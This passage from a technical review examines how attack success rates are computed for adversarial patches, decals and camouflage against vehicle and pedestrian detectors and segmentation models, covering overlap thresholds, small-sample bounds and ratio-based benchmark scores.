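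With only three runs of each version, the ranges would separate completely 10% of the time even if the colours made no difference, because two of the 20 ways to pick three results out of six give either the three highest or the three lowest. No result from three runs against three can therefore reach the usual 5% standard, but with four against four the figure would be 2 in 70, or about 3%. All the rows of the table come from the same six decals, so they aren't independent confirmations of one another.

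The 12.7% reported earlier for SegFormer-B0 is the lowest of its three runs, which average 14.7%. The tables by angle and height use the decal from that run. Reporting only the best run would have given 17.2% for the same method.

Small design choices can matter more than the seed. The researchers made three more decals from random sets of eight colours that closely matched the printer's in lightness and vividness but differed in hue. Their success rates on SegFormer-B0 were 3.5%, 11.3% and 13.6%. Each set had only one run, but the rates varied about three times as much as those from different seeds. The success rate of one decal is therefore a poor guide to that of another made by almost the same method.

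### A model that looked immune

In Sato and Chen's lane tests, PolyLaneNet looked robust because the attack made for it was weak. Swin-T shows the same problem more clearly, because the researchers found the fault and fixed it.

Each decal was made with full access to the model it targeted, either Swin-T or ConvNeXt-T. These segmentation models use the same component to produce the final labels but different networks to process the image. The decal made for ConvNeXt-T had an ASR of 12.5% and the one made for Swin-T had an ASR of 0.5%, compared with 0.3% for the control. This looked like evidence that Swin-T is protected by its design, which compares parts of the image within small windows.

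The optimiser's records suggested another explanation. An optimiser is meant to lower a *loss*, a number that is high while the attack is failing. The loss fell by 12% over 3,000 steps for ConvNeXt-T but rose by 8% for Swin-T. The earlier transfer test was also a warning sign. The decal made for SegFormer-B0 and RetinaNet had scored 3.9% on Swin-T, and an attacker with full access to a model should do at least as well as one who has never seen it.

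The fault was probably in how the loss treated pixels that the model was sure about. The loss used p, the probability that a pixel belongs to a vehicle. The optimiser adjusts the decal in proportion to how strongly p responds to a change in the model's internal score, and that response is

p × (1 − p)

A pixel with p = 0.5 has a response of 0.25. On Swin-T, the typical vehicle pixel outside the decal had a p of about 0.9997, so its response was roughly 0.0003, some 900 times weaker. The optimiser therefore had almost no information about which changes would help.

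The researchers replaced p with the log-odds, log(p ÷ (1 − p)), which respond equally at every level of confidence, and also changed how the optimiser chooses the decal's colours. The ASR rose from 0.5% to 5.9% (5.6% net) on Swin-T and from 12.5% to 16.2% (15.2% net) on ConvNeXt-T. Because they made both changes at once, the comparison doesn't show how much each contributed. Swin-T still looks harder to attack than ConvNeXt-T, though this rests on one run per model.

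The success rate also depends on how many scenes one decal has to work in. For 24 near-vertical images of the pickups, the researchers made a separate decal for each image, and all 24 attacks on SegFormer-B0 succeeded, even with the limits on colour and design. The single decal for all vehicles succeeded on 41.7% of the same images. The comparison isn't exact because the researchers left out the simulated printing process for the separate decals, and they describe the 100% as an upper bound. The gap still suggests caution with rates such as the 97.5% of Sato and colleagues, who made a new road patch for every trial.

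### No successes in 21 pairs

For the physical test, the researchers printed the decal, put it on two die-cast model vehicles and photographed each scene with and without it, which gave 24 pairs of photos. In 21 pairs, the scaled-up camera height fell within the range of the simulation. The target model, the detector RetinaNet, found the vehicle both with and without the decal in all 21, so the ASR was zero.

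A zero in a small test doesn't mean that the true rate is zero. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, each attack fails with probability 1 − p, and the chance that all 21 fail is

(1 − p)²¹

The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%. Setting (1 − p)²¹ = 0.05 and solving gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/21) = 0.133

At any true rate above 13.3%, a run of 21 failures would happen less than 5% of the time. The calculation needs 21 independent trials, however, and the photos come from only seven poses, each a fixed arrangement of camera and vehicle. Photos from one pose share the viewing angle, the distance and the position of the decal, so if the attack fails in one, it will probably fail in the others. If only the poses are independent, the bound is

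p = 1 − 0.05^(1/7) = 0.348

The test would then rule out only rates above about 35%. The right bound is probably between 13% and 35%, depending on how similar the photos from each pose are.

With the decal, RetinaNet's confidence fell by an average of 0.024 (95% interval 0.001 to 0.067, which excludes zero). But most of that fall came from one pose, where confidence fell by an average of 0.150. Without that pose, the overall average fall is 0.003. The researchers sensibly treat the result as an anomaly rather than a detected effect.

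The bound leaves out one reported success, which came from the other three pairs, equivalent to heights below the simulated range. RetinaNet found the vehicle in two of the three clean photos and lost it in one of those two when the decal was added. Leaving these pairs out is reasonable because the bound is for a stated range of heights. Including them gives one success in 23 trials, for which the same method gives an upper bound of about 19%, even if all the photos are independent.

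The paper says the test can't exclude "the simulated near-nadir rate of 0.121", where near-nadir means looking almost straight down, but it doesn't say which model had this rate. The rate doesn't fit RetinaNet, which had an overall ASR of 5.1% in the simulation, and no detector exceeded 11% at any angle. It doesn't fit SegFormer-B0 either, which had a rate of 28.9% within 10° of vertical. The closest of this decal's overall rates in the twelve conditions is SegFormer-B0's 12.7%, but that covers all angles. The paper mentions earlier versions of its experiments, so the 0.121 may come from one of them, but this is a guess.

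RetinaNet's own simulated success rate of 5.1% is a better comparison. At that rate, the chance of no success in 21 independent trials is 0.949²¹, or 33%, so the absence of physical successes would be unsurprising even if the simulation were exactly right. A 95% chance of seeing at least one success would require 58 independent pairs. Distinguishing the attack from the control would require far more pairs, since RetinaNet's net success in the simulation was only 1.7%.

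### Three test vehicles

The simulated results have the same problem of dependent trials on a larger scale. If the 1,800 attackable images for SegFormer-B0 were independent, the usual 95% interval around 12.7% would be only about 1.5 percentage points either way. But the images all show the same three vehicles, so an interval that narrow would describe those vehicles well but give little information about others.

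Shrestha and colleagues therefore calculated their intervals with a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole vehicles. Many times over, they drew three vehicles at random from the three, with repeats allowed, and calculated the rate over all the images of the drawn vehicles. A 95% interval leaves out the lowest and highest 2.5% of these rates.

With three vehicles there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 equally likely draws. One draw picks the least affected vehicle all three times, and another picks the most affected vehicle all three times. Each has a probability of 3.7%, which is more than the 2.5% cut off at each end, so the interval runs from the rate for the least affected vehicle to the rate for the most affected one. The interval can therefore exclude zero only if the effect appears on all three vehicles.

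The researchers call such intervals conservative, which is true for judging whether the decal works on these three vehicles, but the intervals are too narrow for vehicles in general. An interval from the lowest to the highest of three randomly chosen vehicles misses the median vehicle whenever all three fall on the same side of it. This would happen in 25% of such studies instead of 5%, because the chance is the same as that of three coin tosses all matching.

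The three vehicles aren't a random sample either. The researchers optimised the decal on two hatchbacks, two sports cars, two SUVs and a truck cab. They kept the only box truck and both pickups for the test, which therefore included no passenger cars and only types of vehicle that the decal wasn't optimised on. The rates may underestimate the success of an attacker who knows what type of vehicle the decal is for. Testing more vehicles would help much more than adding images of the same three, and the researchers note that in a simulation this only requires more vehicle models and computing time.

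### Die-cast models and full-size vehicles

Testing on die-cast models relies on a simple rule of photography:

length in the image = focal length × real length ÷ distance

If a vehicle's size and its distance from the camera shrink by the same factor, the vehicle takes up the same number of pixels. A 25-centimetre scale model seen from 2.5 metres looks as big as a 4.5-metre car seen from 45 metres. The researchers used this rule to convert each camera distance into an equivalent flying height.

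The rule covers size and viewing angle but not much else. A model's paint and plastic reflect light differently from a real vehicle, and photos taken indoors or on a driveway don't include haze or drone motion. All the photos were taken from nearly straight above, and the decal was on a pickup's cargo bed instead of a roof. The researchers argue that the decal covered a similar share of the surface, 72% of the bed compared with 78% of the simulated truck's roof, but elsewhere the paper gives the truck's figure as about 18%. They state that the bound doesn't apply to full-size vehicles outdoors.

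The test also left out segmentation models, on which the simulated decal had its largest effects, and measured the attack on a detector that the decal had barely affected in simulation. The researchers tried one segmentation model on the clean photos, but it reached an IoU of 0.5 in only 5 of 24, and they report no success rate for it. Even if the attack had failed on all five, the upper bound on its success rate would still have been 45%.

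The paper cites two independent studies as consistent with its physical result, but only one is. Hartnett and colleagues put a printed patch 1.2 metres wide on the roof of a Jeep, filmed it from a drone, mostly from about 120 metres up, and found no frame in which the patch worked as intended. They don't say how many frames they checked, so their result doesn't give an upper bound on the success rate. They also point out a severe mismatch of scale. One of the patches would have been 48 metres wide on the ground at the resolution of the satellite images they used to optimise it. In a digital example, shrinking a patch to 89.5% of its size removed its effect. Their failure is good evidence that patches don't tolerate changes of scale, but weak evidence about a decal designed at the right scale.

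The other study, by Woo and Lee, concludes the opposite, that patches remain effective once printed. Its physical results aren't a separate test either, because the table repeats figures from *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021), by Du, Chen and colleagues, which it cites.

Du and colleagues put printed patches on real cars and filmed them from a building about 40 metres up and from a drone at 60 metres. They compared the detector's average objectness score with and without the patch. For roof patches on three cars in a car park, the score fell to 21%, 51% and 75% of its normal level. In their digital test of the same car park, a random pattern cut scores by an average of 51%, to about 49% of normal, so two of the three printed patches were no more effective than a random pattern pasted in by software. This comparison is rough because the measures and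 images differ. Du and colleagues didn't film the cars with a printed random pattern, which would have allowed a direct comparison.

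## Pedestrian detection and the choice of overlap threshold

Most studies of printed patches that hide people report mean average precision (mAP), the detection score that Hartnett and colleagues used for aerial photos. Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* that both mAP and the usual ASR overstate the danger of these patches. Under either metric, an attack can count as a success even when the detector still draws a box on part of the person.

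### Mean average precision as an attack score

To calculate mAP, researchers match the detector's boxes to the people in the image, usually requiring an IoU of at least 0.5. They then calculate precision and recall as for lanes, with boxes and people in place of predicted and true lines. Lowering the confidence cut-off keeps more boxes, which tends to raise recall and lower precision. Average precision is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and mAP is its mean over all classes.

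*DPatch* (2018), an early patch attack on detectors, treats a larger drop in mAP as a more successful attack and reports a drop from 65.7% to zero for one detector. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, a later paper, also uses mAP to measure success and reports 6.95% for one detector under attack. Neither figure shows how many objects or people the detector stopped detecting altogether.

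### Seen but counted as missed

Suppose a detector normally draws one box around a pedestrian. With a patch, it draws one box around the top 45% of that area and another around the bottom 45%. Each has an IoU of 0.45 with the original, so neither matches. The person counts as missed and both boxes count as false alarms, even though together they cover 90% of the original box.

If the detector draws only the upper box, the IoU is still 0.45 and the person still counts as missed. Cao and colleagues argue that a car would slow down or stop for this "smaller" pedestrian anyway.

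They give the usual ASR as

ASR = 1 − (people with a matching box under attack ÷ all people in the reference)

If an attack splits all ten people in a test set in this way, mAP is 0 and the ASR is 100%, but the detector still puts boxes on every one of them. Extra boxes can also lower mAP when the detector still has a good box for the person, but they don't affect the ASR in that case.

The reference here is the detector's output on the clean image rather than human labels. This limits the count to the attackable subset and gives each person in it a starting IoU of exactly 1, so the margin effect described for segmentation doesn't arise. But if the detector mistakes a post for a person in the clean image, the post is counted as a person the attack should hide.

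### The practical attack success rate

Cao and colleagues propose a practical attack success rate (PASR), which they calculate in three steps:

1. The attack hides a person only if no predicted box touches that person's reference box, so the IoU is 0 for every box.
2. An image counts as a success if the attack hides at least one person in it.
3. Images in which the detector finds nobody without the patch don't count.

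PASR = images in which the attack hides at least one person ÷ images with at least one clean detection

In the example of the ten split pedestrians, the PASR is 0%. But the definition both makes the overlap rule much stricter and counts each image, instead of each person, as a trial.

The researchers tested their attack, P³A, on 11 detectors and nine datasets, two of everyday photos and seven of driving scenes. They optimised each patch on one detector using everyday photos, then pasted it onto every detected person in the test images.

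The paper reports a PASR of "up to" 52% across models and 54% across datasets, but these figures seem to be averages, not maximums. PASR averages 52% for patches tested on detectors they weren't made for, and 54.7% on the seven driving datasets. T-SEA, the earlier attack that P³A builds on, averages 44% and 46% in the same tests. P³A's best single result is 85.67%, for a patch made with the detector SSD and tested on YOLO v3-tiny. On the three newest detectors, its rates range from 34% to 52%.

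For a physical test, they printed patches on A4 paper and fixed them to the chest of a person standing still. They filmed from a car approaching at about 7 km/h and measured the longest unbroken time for which a detector completely missed the person. This was 2.30 seconds for P³A, 0.40 for AdvPatch and 0.30 for T-SEA. The detector found the person reliably when the sheet of paper was blank. The length of an unbroken miss is a better measure of danger than the share of frames missed, but they don't report repeated runs, so the test doesn't show how often the patch would work.

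### Attacks that change places

The choice of score can reverse the ranking of attacks. The table shows results for patches made with YOLO v2 and tested on Faster R-CNN, averaged over eight datasets. A lower mAP means a stronger attack.

| Patch | mAP under attack | ASR | PASR |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| P³A | 27.0% | 52.6% | 47.5% |
| T-SEA | 53.4% | 32.4% | 26.0% |
| AdvTshirt | 62.9% | 36.5% | 44.9% |
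| NAP | 65.0% | 34.4% | 43.1% |
| AdvPatch | 74.7% | 24.4% | 31.6% |
| Random pattern | 82.5% | 17.0% | 23.1% |

T-SEA has the second-best mAP of the 14 attacks compared but the worst PASR, only 3 percentage points above a random pattern. P³A's own lead over AdvTshirt also shrinks, from 16 points on ASR to less than 3 on PASR.

P³A sometimes scores worse than a competing attack on PASR, the measure its creators designed. For patches made with YOLO v3 and tested on COCO, a set of everyday photos, P³A has the better mAP (24.3%, against 47.8% for T-SEA) and the better ASR (55.4% against 47.0%), but the worse PASR (31.6% against 38.9%). The same reversal occurs in five of the 16 comparisons on everyday photos. Cao and colleagues take such cases as evidence that mAP can't accurately reflect an attack's effect. The cases show that the measures disagree, but not which one better predicts danger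 on the road.

### More people, more successes

A person whom no box touches also counts as missed under the usual overlap rule, so a stricter rule that counts only such people as missed can't raise the success rate per person. Yet PASR is higher than ASR for four of the six patches in the table, and P³A's average PASR on the driving datasets (54.7%) is slightly above its average ASR (53.1%). The increase must come from counting images instead of people.

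Suppose an image shows k people and the attack hides each one independently with probability p. The chance that it hides nobody is (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance that the image counts as a success is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p = 0.1, the expected PASR depends heavily on the crowd:

| People in each image | Expected PASR |
|---:|---:|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 19% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |

The patch works equally well in every row. Conversely, a PASR of 52% could mean that the attack hides 52% of people in images with one person, or 14% of people in images with five.

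A difference in PASR between two datasets may therefore reflect only how crowded their images are. Cao and colleagues list the number and resolution of the images in each dataset, but not the number of people per image, so readers can't correct for this. Comparisons between detectors have the same problem, because k is the number of people the detector finds in the clean image. A detector that finds more people gives the attack more chances and can look less robust for that reason alone.

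The formula probably overstates the effect, because people in one image share the same light and, in these tests, the same patch. If the attack always hid either everyone or nobody, the PASR would stay at 10% however many people were present. The PASR on real images should fall between 10% and the formula's prediction.

Researchers could avoid the problem by also reporting the share of people hidden, or by grouping images by the number of people in them. Comparing attacks on the same images with the same detector, as in the table for Faster R-CNN, is safer because the crowding is identical. Crowding can still raise or lower an attack's score, though, depending on which images the attack hides people in.

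### When any touching box counts

Crowding can also lower the PASR. Suppose two pedestrians have boxes 100 pixels wide and 300 tall that overlap by a strip 10 pixels wide. The attack removes one pedestrian's box, but the detector still finds the other pedestrian. The remaining box has an IoU of 3,000 ÷ 57,000, or about 0.05, with the hidden pedestrian's ground-truth box, so the hidden pedestrian counts as detected.

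A stray box that overlaps the edge of a lone pedestrian by even a single pixel has the same effect, though a car might not brake for a narrow box beside the kerb. PASR can therefore understate an attack, because a box that contains almost none of the person counts as a detection. The usual rule can overstate one, because a box around someone's head and chest may not count.

Cao and colleagues defend the strict rule on safety grounds. They argue that a predicted box with a small overlap still alerts the system to a possible hazard and leads it to act cautiously, while with no overlap the car may continue without detecting the hazard. They did not test how cars respond to boxes with small overlaps, and whether a missed detection changes how the car drives is a separate question.

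Missing one critical pedestrian can cause a collision however many others the detector finds, which is the argument given for the "any person" rule. But PASR doesn't check whether the missed pedestrian is critical, so a distant person on the pavement counts as much as someone in front of the car.

They also appeal to regulation, quoting a statement that the US standard for automatic emergency braking "requires a 100% pass rate". They attribute these words to the standard, but their footnote links to a test-equipment company's website. Passing such a test also depends on how the whole car behaves. The standard is a good reason to take a single missed pedestrian seriously, but it doesn't support an IoU of zero as the threshold.

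### How much the threshold changes

A threshold between 0 and 0.5 would ignore slivers while still accepting a box around someone's upper body. *AdvSerial* (2026), a study of adversarial clothing, gives success rates for the same patches at five thresholds, measured on computer-generated people:

| Detector and patch | IoU 0.1 | IoU 0.3 | IoU 0.5 | IoU 0.7 | IoU 0.9 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
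| YOLO v2, plain white | 14.3% | 14.3% | 17.0% | 42.3% | 98.9% |
| YOLO v2, AdvSerial | 89.7% | 89.7% | 89.7% | 91.8% | 99.4% |
| Faster R-CNN, plain white | 5.1% | 5.1% | 5.5% | 13.0% | 72.3% |
| Faster R-CNN, T-SEA | 18.5% | 18.7% | 22.9% | 40.2% | 89.0% |
| Faster R-CNN, AdvSerial | 76.6% | 76.6% | 79.2% | 80.2% | 92.8% |

At an overlap threshold of 0.9, a plain white patch counts as a successful attack on YOLO v2 almost every time, because the detector rarely draws a box that accurate. The optimised pattern's lead over the white patch drops from 73 percentage points at a threshold of 0.5 to less than 1 point at 0.9.

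The threshold matters much less below 0.5. Lowering it to 0.1 doesn't change AdvSerial's rate on YOLO v2, and it removes about a fifth of T-SEA's successes on Faster R-CNN. Partial boxes therefore explain few of the successes in this test, though they probably matter more in the tests of Cao and colleagues. On INRIA, a set of everyday photos, T-SEA's patch for YOLO v2 had an average ASR of 53.4% but a PASR of 24.5%. How often the usual rule overstates an attack's success seems to depend on the patch, the detector and the images.

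In *A Unified Evaluation Framework of Physical Adversarial Robustness*, Liang, Luo and Yuan (2026) avoid the crowding problem by using only images with one person. They count only images in which the model still finds the person behind a plain grey square the same size as the patch, rather than subtracting this control's success rate. They then sort the failures into three kinds: no box, a box on the patch, and a box that matches neither the patch nor the person.

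For the detector YOLO11s, the attack succeeded on 78.3% of these images, and in 72.8% the detector drew no box at all, so the strict rule would change little. Results were very different for Grounding DINO Tiny, which finds objects from a text description, on street images from Waymo. The attack succeeded on 62.1% of images: 8.8% had no box, 16.6% had a box on the patch, and 36.7% had a box that matched neither the patch nor the person. A box on the patch touches the person wearing it, so Cao and colleagues would count it as a failed attack. By their rule, the success rate would be between 8.8% and 45.5%.

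Liang and colleagues, by contrast, argue that a misplaced box is more dangerous than none, because the rest of the system can't tell it from a correct one. Part of this disagreement comes from how they define the third kind of failure. It includes any box with an IoU below 0.5 with both the person and the patch, so a box around someone's head and shoulders can fall in the same group as one on the far side of the street. Cao and colleagues' argument is more convincing for the first box, and Liang and colleagues' for the second. Separating boxes that cover a substantial part of the person from those that don't would make the results easier to interpret. Liang and colleagues tested their patches only digitally.

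Changing the overlap threshold does not change the confidence cut-off, which also affects the ASR. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images* (2026) counts a person as detected only if a box has an IoU above 0.5 and a score of at least 0.7. A small drop in confidence can therefore count as a success, as with the roof decals. In simulation, the ASR was 4.65% for ordinary clothing, 38.19% for a random pattern and 86.38% for an optimised one. The strict cut-off may partly explain the high rate for the random pattern, but checking this would require testing the same images with a lower cut-off.

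### Fake objects and removed objects

When an attack aims to make the detector report an object that isn't there, a predicted box that overlaps the patch is evidence of success. *APRICOT* (2019), a set of photos of printed patches designed for such attacks, counts a false detection if its IoU with the patch is at least 0.10. The threshold is low because a patch can produce many small boxes, which the researchers regard as a valid threat, and a threshold of 0.5 would discard many of them.

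*On Data Fabrication in Collaborative Vehicular Perception* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2023) uses opposite success rules for adding a fake object and removing a real one. It studies cars that share data from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with lasers. The attacker controls one of the cars and sends false data to another, without placing any physical object on the road. Each attack has a target region, and its success depends on the highest IoU between that region and any predicted box. Adding an object succeeds if this IoU is above 0, and removing one succeeds if it is exactly 0.

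Their main attacks succeeded in 86% to 99% of the simulated scenarios. They also tested an earlier attack by Tu and colleagues, which is designed to cause as many detection errors as possible anywhere in the scene. It added an average of 56.2 false boxes per frame and reduced average precision to nearly 1%. But when the goal was to change detections in a chosen region, it succeeded in only 21.7% of attempts to add an object and 14.0% of attempts to remove one.

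Even 21.7% overstates the attack's success, because one of 56 scattered boxes may touch the target region by chance. The average IoU for these attempts was 0.01. If that average covers all the scenarios, the successful boxes had an average IoU of about 0.05, compared with 0.5 to 0.6 for the fake objects created by Zhang and colleagues' two main attacks. The rule "IoU above 0" is strict for an attacker who wants to remove an object, since a single overlapping box makes the attempt fail, but very lenient for one who wants to add an object at a particular place.

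## Success rates computed as a ratio of two scores

Some detection studies report a success rate without checking which objects the attack hid. They score the detector on clean images and again on attacked images, then report how much of the clean score the attack removed. Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *PADetBench*, define the rate as

ASR = 1 − (score under attack ÷ clean score)

PADetBench reports ASR as the relative drop in a detector's score, not as a share of trials. If the score falls from 0.80 to 0.20, the ASR is 75%. The lane formula of Han and colleagues also used a relative drop, but only to decide whether each image counted as a success.

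### A benchmark in a driving simulator

PADetBench is a benchmark that tests attacks and detectors under the same conditions. Lian and colleagues built it in CARLA, the simulator that Nesti and colleagues used for their billboards. It covers 48 detectors and 23 attacks on vehicles, pedestrians and traffic signs. The main tests use 7,200 images per attack, one for each combination of three objects, ten kinds of weather, three locations, five camera distances, eight directions around the object and two camera elevations.

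The simulator repeats every view exactly, so the clean and attacked images differ only in what covers the object. Real photographs can't match this, because the camera angle and the shadows change between shots. A third set of images, used as a control, shows the object covered in random noise.

Two features of the setup affect the rates. The researchers used finished patterns that other teams had optimised on other detectors, so the results mostly measure transfer. A few of the patterns were made for other tasks, to fool aerial detectors or models that estimate depth. The researchers also spread pedestrian patches, which are usually designed for a frontal view, over the whole body, so the benchmark doesn't test those attacks quite as their designers intended.

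### One attack under three scores

The formula works with any score, and Lian and colleagues apply it to several. Three of them are:

- *mAP50*, the mean average precision when a box needs an IoU of 0.5 to match. (The paper calls 0.5 a confidence threshold, but in this notation it normally refers to IoU.)
- *mAP50:95*, the average of mAP over thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.
- *mAR50*, the mean average recall at a threshold of 0.5, which is roughly the share of objects that the detector finds.

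The table applies the formula to the published scores for three detectors. The attack is ACTIVE, a camouflage pattern for vehicles.

| Detector and score | Clean | Random noise | ACTIVE | ASR, noise | ASR, ACTIVE |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ATSS, mAP50 | 0.830 | 0.477 | 0.231 | 42.5% | 72.2% |
| ATSS, mAP50:95 | 0.238 | 0.156 | 0.077 | 34.5% | 67.6% |
| ATSS, mAR50 | 0.973 | 0.808 | 0.518 | 17.0% | 46.8% |
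| EfficientNet, mAP50 | 0.881 | 0.711 | 0.506 | 19.3% | 42.6% |
| EfficientNet, mAP50:95 | 0.252 | 0.225 | 0.168 | 10.7% | 33.3% |
| EfficientNet, mAR50 | 0.977 | 0.974 | 0.912 | 0.3% | 6.7% |
| YOLOv5, mAP50 | 0.886 | 0.760 | 0.744 | 14.2% | 16.0% |
| YOLOv5, mAP50:95 | 0.259 | 0.227 | 0.223 | 12.4% | 13.9% |
| YOLOv5, mAR50 | 0.975 | 0.979 | 0.967 | −0.4% | 0.8% |

The same images of an attack on EfficientNet give an ASR of 43%, 33% or 7%, depending on which score is used. The choice of score also changes how the detectors compare. ATSS loses 1.7 times as large a share of its score as EfficientNet when measured by mAP50, and seven times as large a share when measured by recall.

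Recall falls less because a vehicle counts towards it if any box matches, while average precision also falls when the matching box has a lower confidence than boxes drawn around nothing. Evaluations of this kind usually keep boxes with very low confidence. If this one did, a recall of 0.967 could include vehicles that a real car's software, with its stricter cut-off, would ignore.

Lian and colleagues prefer recall for judging attacks. They argue that an attacker wants to cause mispredictions, and one minus recall is the share of true objects that the detector misses. This is a good reason to choose recall over average precision, which mixes missed objects with false alarms. But one minus recall is the old error rate from classification, which includes objects that the detector would miss without an attack. Dividing by the clean score only partly corrects for these.

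An attack success rate (ASR) is hard to check if the score used to compute it isn't named. Lian and colleagues write that ACTIVE's ASR exceeds 70%, and their ASR charts use mAR50. But in their table of mAR50 scores, ACTIVE's highest rate appears to be 69%, on the detector DETR. Its rate exceeds 70% on several detectors, including ATSS, when computed from mAP50.

The random noise accounts for much of the damage. On YOLOv5, it lowers mAP50 by 14.2%, so ACTIVE's optimised pattern adds less than 2 percentage points. On ATSS, the noise accounts for 59% of the drop. As with the roof decals, subtracting the control's rate would better measure what the optimisation achieved. But the noise may be too mild a control, because the researchers limited how far it could change each colour value.

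### Losses minus gains

Recall makes it possible to compare the ratio with the ASR from counting trials. Suppose a detector finds F objects in the clean images. Under attack it loses L of them but finds G objects that it had missed before. It now finds F − L + G objects, and if both sets of images show the same objects, the total number of objects cancels out of the ratio:

relative drop = 1 − (F − L + G) ÷ F = (L − G) ÷ F

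The standard formula counts trials in the attackable subset, which is the F objects found in the clean images:

counted ASR = L ÷ F

The counted ASR omits the gains, so the two rates agree only if G is zero, meaning the attack never helps the detector find anything.

Suppose a detector finds 60 of 100 vehicles in the clean images. An attack hides 15 of those 60 but makes the detector find 9 of the other 40, so the detector now finds 54. The relative drop is 10%, and the counted ASR is 25%. If the attack had made the detector find 20 of the other 40 instead of 9, the relative drop would be −8%, but the counted ASR would still be 25%.

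Attacks sometimes raise the score they are meant to lower. The roof decals raised a model's overlap with a plain box truck, and the YOLOv5 results include negative rates. CAMOU, another vehicle camouflage in PADetBench, raised YOLOv5's recall from 0.975 to 0.985, an ASR of −1.0%. CAMOU's ASR on the same images is 8.4% when computed from mAP50, so whether the camouflage appears to help or hurt the detector depends on the score.

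Lian and colleagues report that success rates for attacks on pedestrian detection are mostly below 20% and often negative. A negative rate means the detector scored higher with the attack than without it. They explain a negative rate as an attack "less effective than random guessing", but the formula doesn't compare the attack with anything random. Their other explanation, that an eye-catching pattern may make the person easier to detect, is more plausible.

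Published recall scores limit how far apart the two rates can be. The gains can't exceed the number of objects that the detector missed in the clean images, so the counted ASR is higher than the relative drop by at most

(1 − clean recall) ÷ clean recall

For ATSS, which has a clean recall of 0.973, the counted ASR is less than 3 percentage points above the relative drop. ACTIVE's relative drop of 46.8% therefore corresponds to a counted ASR of between 47% and 50%, if mAR50 is the share of vehicles found. Faster R-CNN has a clean recall of only 0.846, and ACTIVE lowers it to 0.268. The relative drop is 68%, but the counted ASR could be anywhere from 68% to 87%. For a detector that finds only half the objects, the limit on the gap is 100 percentage points, so the relative drop puts no upper limit on the counted ASR.

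This conversion works only for recall. On ATSS, mAP50 fell by 72% but recall fell by 47%, so the drop in mAP50 doesn't measure the share of vehicles the detector lost. A relative drop in mean IoU doesn't measure it either, because mean IoU is an average of overlaps, not a count.

### A weaker detector with a better rate

The classifier identity from the first section, accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − ASR), is always true if the ASR is a relative drop in accuracy, because it is then the definition rearranged. With a counted ASR, it holds only if the attack never corrects a mistake. Otherwise the formula needs a second term:

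accuracy under attack = clean accuracy × (1 − counted ASR) + (1 − clean accuracy) × share of mistakes corrected

In the example with 100 vehicles, the attack corrects 9 of the 40 mistakes, so accuracy under attack is 0.60 × 0.75 + 0.40 × 0.225 = 0.54.

The identity also shows why the relative drop can't rank models by how well they work under attack. Suppose two models have these recall scores:

| Model | Clean | Under attack | Points lost | Relative drop |
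|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0.90 | 0.54 | 36 | 40% |
| B | 0.50 | 0.35 | 15 | 30% |

Model A is better in both columns that describe what the model detects. Under attack, it finds 54% of the objects, while model B finds 35%. A car maker choosing between the two would have no reason to pick model B, even though model B looks more robust by both the relative drop and the number of points lost.

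PADetBench contains a milder case. Computed from mAP50, the ASR of the ACTIVE attack is 41.4% against the detector CornerNet and 42.6% against EfficientNet, which makes CornerNet look slightly more robust. Under attack, however, CornerNet scores 0.438 and EfficientNet scores 0.506. CornerNet has the lower ASR because its score without the attack is also lower, at 0.748 compared with 0.881.

The relative drop is still useful because it separates the effect of the attack from the model's ordinary errors. Model B misses half the objects even without an attack, and those misses shouldn't count towards the attack's success. Measuring how much an attack adds to those errors, or whether a defence has weakened it, requires a figure that takes the clean score into account.

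Relative drops also handle random variation better than the counted ASR does. Suppose a detector has an even chance of finding a distant sign in any photo, and a researcher photographs the sign from 100 positions, once without a sticker and once with a sticker that has no effect. On average, the detector finds the sign in 50 of the clean photos. With the sticker, it misses the sign at 25 of those 50 positions and finds it at 25 of the other 50. The counted ASR is 50%, but the relative drop is zero because the detector still finds the sign in 50 photos. A control with an ordinary sticker would reveal the problem with the counted rate, since it would also score 50%.

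Neither rate accounts for differences in which objects each model finds. A weak model may find only large, nearby objects, which are harder to hide, so its rate covers an easier set. Suppose model B's 50 objects are all among the 90 that model A finds in the clean images, and model A loses 10 of those 50 and 26 of the other 40. On the shared objects, model A's relative drop is 20%, lower than model B's 30%. Its overall drop is higher only because it also finds 40 difficult objects and loses most of them. Comparing models only on the objects that both find without the attack would remove this effect.

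The score under attack shows how well a model will work if someone attacks it, which matters most when choosing a model. The relative drop is the proportion of the model's normal performance that the attack removes. The counted ASR is the chance that the attack hides an object the model would otherwise have found, which is what an attacker targeting a particular car or pedestrian would want to know.

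### Pooling scenes or averaging them

A study with several scenes can add up the objects first and calculate one ratio, or calculate a ratio for each scene and average them. The two methods can rank models differently, even when the models have identical clean scores. In this invented example, each scene has 100 vehicles:

| Scene | Model C, clean | Model C, attacked | Drop | Model D, clean | Model D, attacked | Drop |
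|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Highway by day | 90 | 72 | 20% | 90 | 54 | 40% |
| Street at night | 20 | 4 | 80% | 20 | 12 | 40% |
| Pooled | 110 | 76 | 31% | 110 | 66 | 40% |
| Average of the two drops | | | 50% | | | 40% |

Model C is more robust by the pooled ratio and model D by the average. The pooled ratio is also an average, but weighted by the number of vehicles the model detects in each scene without the attack. Model C's failure at night hardly affects its pooled ratio, because it detects few vehicles at night even without the attack.

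The pooled ratio is the right figure for the total number of vehicles the attack removes, provided the test has a realistic mix of scenes. The average of per-scene ratios gives difficult scenes more influence, but it can be unstable. If a model detects two vehicles in a scene and loses one under attack, that scene contributes a drop of 50%, and if it detects none to begin with, the ratio is undefined. Publishing the clean and attacked scores for each scene would let readers calculate either figure.

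### Stripes from electromagnetic interference

An attacker can interfere with the camera instead of placing an object in front of it. *Is Your Autonomous Vehicle Safe?* (Liao, Yan and colleagues, 2025) studies electromagnetic signals that disrupt a camera's circuits. The camera sends its image row by row, and when the interference makes it lose some rows, the software misreads the colours of the rows that follow, leaving coloured stripes across the picture.

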